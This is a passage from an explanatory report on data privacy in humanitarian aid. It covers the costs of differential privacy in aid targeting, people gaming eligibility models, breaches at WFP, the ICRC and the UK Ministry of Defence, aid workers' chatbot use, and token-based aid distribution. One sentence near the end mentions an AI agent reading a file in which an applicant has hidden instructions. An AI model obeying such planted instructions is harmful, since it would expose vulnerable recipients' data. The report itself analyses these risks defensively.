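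Protecting each person instead, by limiting the trips counted and adding more noise, raised the province-level error for Kunduz from 2.0–2.6% to 15–18%. It lowered the district-level error for Lake Kivu to about 5%, probably because the larger noise lifted more small counts above 15. The study's preprint (Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock, 2023) shows that the limit applied to each day separately, so at ε = 0.5 a day, a person's total ε for the week would still be 3.5.

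The researchers also ran a membership inference attack on 100 Afghan subscribers. Its average AUC was only 0.62 to 0.63 on the raw counts, and the noise reduced this by at most 3%. Because the attack was weak even without the noise, the test gives little evidence that the noise helped. The main benefit of the noise is its formal privacy guarantee, which is weak for people who travel often.

### Why hiding people conflicts with choosing them

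Differential privacy is designed to make it difficult to tell one person from another, which an agency has to do when it gives cash to poor people but not when it counts travellers.

Suppose the agency wants to be 99% sure that noise will not change its decision about the widow. If her record shows that she is poor, it must select her at least 99% of the time. If her record showed that she was well off, it must select her at most 1% of the time. Differential privacy allows the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second (with δ at zero), so

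0.99 ≤ e^ε × 0.01, and therefore ε ≥ ln 99 ≈ 4.6

At ε = 1, the agency could be at most 73.1% sure. The same limit applies to a membership attack, because the agency and the attacker both have to tell two versions of one person's data apart.

In *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, Kohli and Blumenstock (2024) prove a general version of this result and estimate the cost of privacy protection for Togo's Novissi programme. In their simulation, the phone companies give the programme a protected copy of their records. The programme trains a model on that copy and selects the 29% of people with the lowest predicted spending. The test data contained ten facts about phone use, such as the number of night-time calls, for each of about 4,200 surveyed subscribers. The researchers scaled the results up to Togo's 4.95 million adults.

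Compared with using the original records, the programme would wrongly exclude 115,000 more poor people under standard differential privacy at an ε of about 4, and 240,000 more under k-anonymity, even at k = 2, where each record has to match only one other. The programme had places for about 1.4 million people, so these figures are 8% and 17% of those it was meant to reach. Because the number of places is fixed, someone better off takes the place of each person wrongly excluded.

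The k-anonymity test was unusually strict because it treated all ten facts as identifying fields. An agency that blurred only the facts an outsider might know would probably lose less accuracy.

### Hiding only small differences

Kohli and Blumenstock propose a variant called targeted differential privacy. They scale the records so that no two can be more than 2 units apart, then choose a distance, B. The usual ε limit applies only when one person's record changes by B or less. At B = 2, this is ordinary differential privacy. At B = 0.25, the noise hides the difference between the widow and someone who uses a phone in almost the same way, but not necessarily the difference between her and a rich trader.

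In the Togo simulation, B = 0.25 with an ε of about 4 wrongly excluded only about 2,000 more poor people than the original records did. The researchers also tested three attacks and scored the protection against each from 0 to 1:

- **Singling out** means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the original data. The score rose by 8,480% compared with the original records and was 12.6% below the score for standard differential privacy.
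- For **attribute inference**, the score rose by 7,300% and was 3.4% below standard differential privacy.
- **Distinguishing** means telling which of two possible versions of a person's record produced the released data. The score was only 6.66%, compared with 83.5% for standard differential privacy.

The first two increases look enormous because the original scores were close to zero. Nearly every original record was unique, so singling people out was trivial. The first two scores also depend on the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack could lower them. The distinguishing score is derived mathematically from the method, so it is the safer guide to what a determined attacker might achieve.

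The ordinary guarantee is also very weak, with an ε of about 32, because moving a record 2 units takes eight steps of 0.25 and each step adds about 4 to ε. An ε that large gives no meaningful protection against someone trying to learn whether the widow's record looks like a poor person's or a rich person's. The programme needs that information to choose her, so any method that preserves it also leaves it available to a thief who copies the data.

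The figure of 2,000 is imprecise because it corresponds to fewer than two of the 4,200 people surveyed, while 115,000 corresponds to about 98. The large gap between the methods is convincing, but another survey could easily show that the targeted method excludes no one, or a few thousand more people.

### Who is not supposed to see the data?

The cost of privacy protection in Togo depends on withholding the original records from the programme. There is another option if the programme or the phone company can hold exact records.

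*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) uses joint differential privacy, which lets the widow's data determine her own result but limits how much those data can change everyone else's. For example, an agency could use noisy counts to set a cut-off, then privately tell each family whether its exact score falls below it. Changing the widow's score would barely move the cut-off, so other families could learn almost nothing about her even if they all compared results. The agency would set the cut-off slightly low to avoid overspending, which would leave a few places unused.

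Jacobsen and Kohli prove that the loss from this kind of privacy becomes negligible in a large enough population, provided the budget grows with the population. This is consistent with the Togo result because the two methods hide data from different people. Joint differential privacy offers no protection if someone steals the agency's files, or if neighbours see the widow collect her money.

They also compare choosing individuals for aid with choosing whole areas, which requires less personal information. In their model, choosing areas works better when the budget is small, surveys are expensive, inequality between areas is high and individual need is hard to predict. The strength of the privacy protection makes little difference to which approach is better, so an agency in these conditions might choose areas even if privacy were not a concern. In Togo, though, the phone model ranked households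 somewhat better than either method of choosing by area.

### People and attacks missing from the tests

All the estimates are based on people who have phones. *Poverty Mapping* describes a study in Afghanistan that combined phone and survey data to identify poor households, with an AUC of 0.78. The study excluded households without a phone. Kohli and Blumenstock cite estimates that 81% of women and 87% of men in low- and middle-income countries own a phone. Their Togo figures apply subscribers' error rates to all adults, so the figures do not count people the programme would miss for lack of a phone, with or without privacy protection.

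The trip data came from between 541,000 and 7.12 million subscribers. An agency working in one camp would have much smaller counts, so the same noise and cut-off would distort them more.

Neither the trip study nor the Togo study tested poisoned data. If someone used many phones to create 200 false trips to one district, the published count would still rise by about 200 at ε = 0.5, and supplies might go to the wrong place.

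### Applicants who learn the rules

People may also change their own data to qualify for aid. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite research in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula that determined eligibility for benefits, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

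Björkegren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks the app paid them to change one behaviour, such as sending more texts, which showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. In other weeks it offered them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if a model classified them as, for example, high earners. Only some participants saw the model's formula.

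Showing people the formula made standard models 23% less accurate on average. Models built to give less weight to behaviours that were easy to fake lost only about 8% of their accuracy. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate that outgoing calls were about 14 times as costly to manipulate as outgoing texts. Their model for predicting income therefore cut the weight on texts by about 80% and on calls by only 19%.

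The robust model should do slightly worse than the standard model if nobody games it. When participants did not know the formula, its predicted error was $3.58, compared with $3.57 for the standard model. When they did know it, the predicted error was $3.59 for the robust model and $3.88 for the standard one. An extra cent of predicted error is a small sacrifice for being able to explain a decision to the person it affects. However, the experiment offered modest weekly rewards, and a family that needs food has a much stronger reason to change its behaviour.

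Many companies instead keep the formula secret and retrain the model as people adapt. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this sometimes worked poorly or never settled on a stable model. Retraining also needs accurate labels. If families have learned to understate their spending in surveys, their false answers will all push the model in the same direction, even without an organised attack.

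## What limits security measures in humanitarian crises?

The studies in Togo and Kenya assume that an agency has time to choose a protection, tune it and check the results. Agencies in a crisis often lack that time, and the best-known exposures of their data came from much simpler failures than an attack on a model.

### The breach in Gaza

Families in Gaza sign up for food and cash through the World Food Programme's web portal, the Self-Registration Application. According to Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, an open letter from digital rights groups and academics, applicants give the name and identity number of every family member, a phone number, where they are living, any pregnancies or disabilities, and how often they have moved since October 2023. More than 2 million people had registered.

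An anonymous whistleblower told The New Humanitarian, a news organisation in Geneva, that an outside expert had warned WFP about weaknesses in the portal on 12 May 2026, through the agency's feedback channel for aid recipients (Bir, 2026, *UN food agency data breach exposes 600,000 Gaza households*). According to Access Now's summary of the same reporting, the warning reached headquarters on 14 May and staff heard that the problem was solved. The breach happened that day, and nobody noticed for another day or two.

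On 31 May, 17 days after the breach, WFP told recipients on Telegram that "unauthorized parties" had accessed names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations, including neighbourhoods. The message did not mention the health questions. A spokesperson cited in Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* put the number affected at about 600,000 households and said that WFP had acted immediately to shut down the platform. WFP announced the suspension to recipients only on 2 June.

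Registration had reopened by the end of July. Each family now needs a six-digit PIN and a code sent to its phone, and has a limited number of login attempts, according to the Palestinian news site Felesteen's *رابط الأغذية العالمي في غزة يعود للعمل بمزايا أمان جديدة*. These changes would stop someone from opening accounts by trying one identity number after another, but would not fix a flaw that exposed the whole database. WFP appears not to have published the cause or named a culprit.

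Access Now and the other signatories argue that Israel's military uses this kind of data to choose targets. There is no public evidence that the stolen records reached any army, and WFP said it knew of no misuse. Israel controls the population registry behind Palestinian identity numbers, so it would learn little from the names and numbers alone, but it could learn much more from a current phone number and neighbourhood for a family that has moved five times. Fraudsters could use the same details to impersonate WFP.

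### Two earlier breaches

The intruders who attacked the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reached records on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, detainees and separated families. They got in through a known flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched in another company's login software. They then posed as legitimate users, so encryption did not stop them.

The British leak was a mistake by someone working for the Ministry of Defence, who in February 2022 emailed a spreadsheet outside official systems, believing that it covered about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. It actually held details linked to 18,714 applicants, many of whom feared the Taliban because they had worked with British forces. A government-commissioned review concluded in 2025 that appearing in the spreadsheet was unlikely on its own to make someone a target.

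| Breach | Weak point | Time until the organisation noticed | Time until it told the people affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| WFP, May 2026 | A portal open to the internet (exact flaw unpublished) | One or two days, reportedly | 17 days |
| ICRC, November 2021 | A supplier's software, left unpatched | 70 days | 71 days |
| Ministry of Defence, February 2022 | A file with far more in it than the sender realised | About 18 months | About 3 years and 5 months |

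All three were ordinary breaches, not attacks on models. No change to how anyone trained a model would have prevented them.

### Speed, connections and staff

WFP reports that remote registration cut the cost of registering a household in Gaza from $12 to $0.50 and spared families long queues and costly travel. Gaza was in famine in August 2025, and any delay for a security review then could have left people hungry.

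The drawback of online registration is that no interviewer meets the family. WFP lists false locations and cloned registration pages among the known problems with its web platform. Families have a reason to give a false location if aid depends on where they live, and a model trained on the entries would learn from the false ones too.

Poor internet connections create other weaknesses. An interviewer who works offline needs a copy of the records on a tablet, which someone can steal. If the agency blocks a dismissed employee's account, the tablet may keep accepting the old password until it next connects. Security updates also arrive late. Federated learning is harder too, because a clinic with an hour of internet a day would miss many training rounds.

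A shortage of staff also limits security measures. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) notes that the agency removed its regional data protection leads in a 2025 restructuring. In a review of nine country offices, some had written data protection into their procedures and others had nothing. The annual report came out 17 days before the Gaza breach and rated WFP's network security "major improvement needed", but it does not link that rating to the portal.

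The inspectors are also short of staff. Their budget fell by 8.6% in 2025, and they estimate that they now audit each high-risk part of WFP every 3.1 years and each low-risk part every 13.7 years. Eighteen country offices had gone more than ten years without an audit.

Frequent staff changes make these problems worse, because a departing colleague may be the only person who knows which accounts are still in use or where the list matching codes to interviewers is kept.

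### Partners, donors and governments

Most of WFP's work depends on other organisations. In 2021 it contracted 977 charities and similar groups, whose work regularly involved recipients' personal data. WFP (2023) audited this arrangement by visiting or reviewing nine country offices and 16 partners. Many of these partners had no security or privacy policy, and few had anyone responsible for data protection. The partners kept records in a mixture of WFP's system, local databases, spreadsheets and paper.

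Under WFP's *Field Level Agreements Data Protection Conditions Frequently Asked Questions*, WFP decides why and how partners process the data, and partners act on its instructions. WFP therefore remains responsible for the data even when a partner keeps it in a spreadsheet on a laptop WFP has never seen. The audit covered 2021 and early 2022, so some partners may have improved since.

Donors and auditors want evidence that money reached real people and that nobody was paid twice. The Inspector General found duplicate records in four countries, including Ecuador and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and recommended connecting the databases more closely. That would help staff find invented households, which could be used to poison the data, but it would also give an intruder more data from a single break-in. A donor who needs to know how many households received cash can usually work with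 totals instead of a list of names.

An aid agency may find it hard to refuse a government's request for data, because the government can expel it. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had shared details of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees with Myanmar, the country they had fled. The data came from a joint registration by Bangladesh and UNHCR. Most of the refugees interviewed said they had not known that their data would go to Myanmar. UNHCR replied that it had explained the purpose and had kept its request for consent to the sharing separate from aid. Passwords and encryption would not have prevented the sharing, because the Bangladeshi government already had the data.

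### Consent when the alternative is hunger

Consent to data collection means little when people who refuse it go without food. In October 2026, WFP ended monthly aid to 500,000 people in Gaza because it had run out of money, leaving 1.1 million, about half the population, still dependent on it (Khaleej Times, *UN World Food Programme to end monthly aid for 500,000 in Gaza*, 2026). A mother who depends on this aid will tick whatever consent box she is shown. She also can't judge the risk of membership inference or know who might obtain the database in ten years.

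The ICRC's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, the standard guide in the field, advises agencies not to rely on consent where people have no real choice and to use another legal basis, such as protecting someone's life or an important public interest. The agency then has to show that it needs each item of data instead of just pointing to a ticked consent box, but this doesn't make the data any safer.

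Access Now and its co-signatories go further and want agencies to collect no personal data in crises until independent experts have assessed the risks and audited the software. They asked WFP to keep the Gaza portal closed until then. They also insist that these conditions must not delay aid. In a fast-moving emergency, an agency may not be able to meet both demands unless it gives the same ration to everyone in an area without registering them. That is feasible when food is plentiful, but much less so when an agency has to drop a third of its recipients.

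### Case notes in a commercial chatbot

Aid workers have also begun moving data out of their agencies' systems themselves. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), a Humanitarian Leadership Academy survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories, found that 93% had used AI tools, while only 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy.

The 93% is probably too high for aid workers in general. The organisers recruited respondents through their own networks, newsletters and social media, and many were users of the Academy's online learning platform. According to the report, these people were likely to be more comfortable with technology than most of their colleagues. The figure for policies is based on what respondents believed, and some may not have known of a policy that existed.

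The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a follow-up survey from January 2026. Its 1,729 respondents were self-selected, and the results were similar, at 95.3% and 23.3%. Policies were least common in local organisations, where 13% of respondents reported one, compared with 39% in UN agencies. Local organisations also had the most daily users.

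Neither survey measured how many people paste in personal data, but the most common uses were writing, summarising and translating, all of which are needed for case notes.

If a caseworker asks a chatbot to shorten a widow's file, the company that runs the chatbot receives the file as readable text. It usually saves the conversation in the worker's account, and its staff may read the conversation if software flags a possible breach of the company's rules. If the account is personal, the company may also train later models on the text unless the user has switched this off. Business contracts usually prohibit such training.

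If the notes do enter a training set, someone might later extract them, but the saved conversation is a more immediate danger. Anyone who takes over the account can read the conversation, and the agency, which may not know the account exists, can't delete it. Even the worker may not be able to delete it permanently. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order stayed in force for months.

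Removing the widow's name first may not make her file anonymous. AI agents increase the risk because an agent with access to a folder can read every file in it, including a letter in which an applicant has hidden instructions. In the January survey, 29.8% of respondents said they used agents.

A ban would be hard to enforce and might push more people towards personal accounts. An agency would probably do better to provide an approved tool under a business contract, or a small open model on its own computers, and to say which files staff may use with it.

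### What the guidance asks for

The ICRC handbook advises agencies to assess the risks to people before they introduce a new system, and to collect no more than they need. Agencies often fail to follow this advice. In 2023 WFP's auditors found that offices did not consistently complete these assessments for partners' work. Three years later the Inspector General reported that WFP still needed to assess the privacy risks of SCOPE, its main platform for recipients' records.

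iMMAP, a non-profit that manages information for aid agencies, calls for anonymisation and encryption. Each suits a different copy of the data. An analyst who studies needs by district can use an anonymised table, at some cost in accuracy, but whoever hands out food has to know which family is at the counter. The working list therefore has to identify people, and encryption protects it only until an intruder gets hold of a valid account, as happened to the ICRC. An agency that never collected a fact, or has already deleted it, cannot leak it by any of these routes.

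### Aid without a central list

Wang, Lueks and colleagues worked with the ICRC on a way to distribute aid without a central database of recipients, which they describe in *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (2023). Each household carries its own record on a token, which is either a smart card or a phone:

1. At registration, staff check that the household qualifies and store its entitlement on the token, such as two food parcels a month.
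2. At the distribution point, the token uses a secret number and the current month to calculate a code. The station checks that the token is genuine and that nobody has used the code already, then hands over the parcels.
3. The station keeps the code and an encrypted form of the amount. The token's code changes every month, so a thief who copies the station's records cannot follow one family over time.
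4. An auditor can combine the encrypted amounts to check the total against the stock that left the warehouse, without learning what any household received.

The researchers built both versions, proved their security properties mathematically and showed in tests that they could work at scale. People can still lose a token, and a soldier who finds one at a checkpoint learns that its owner receives aid.

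Tokens alone do not stop a family from registering twice. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing a newcomer's fingerprints or similar data with those of everyone already registered. It reveals only whether there is a match and never creates a readable biometric database. The team built three versions, based on multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption and protected hardware, and found that they met the ICRC's needs for speed and accuracy.

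Accuracy matters because each newcomer goes through so many comparisons. If two strangers' fingerprints match by mistake once in a million comparisons, the chance that a newcomer to a registry of 100,000 people gets a false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

One honest family in ten or eleven would appear to be cheating. Combining prints from several fingers makes such errors much rarer. The yes-or-no answer is also a membership test. Someone who controls a registration desk and has a wanted man's fingerprints could find out whether he is in the programme, so the agency has to limit who can run checks and how often.

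Both papers report prototypes, not aid distributions to real recipients. Simpler versions of the idea are already in use. Under a 2019 policy, the ICRC keeps recipients' biometrics on a card that they hold, not in its own database. WFP's Building Blocks, which began in Jordan's refugee camps in 2017, records payments under codes instead of names. But shoppers in the camps identified themselves with an iris scan, which the system checked against UNHCR's database, so the most sensitive data stayed centralized.

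These designs protect the delivery of aid, but a scoring model like the one in Lebanon needs household data earlier, to decide who qualifies. Its formula is a weighted sum, so an interviewer's tablet could calculate the score on the spot, write the entitlement to a card and delete the answers. The agency would still need full records for the few thousand surveyed households used to train the model. For everyone else, it could not correct a score when the model changes, judge an appeal using the original answers, or search those answers for signs of poisoning.
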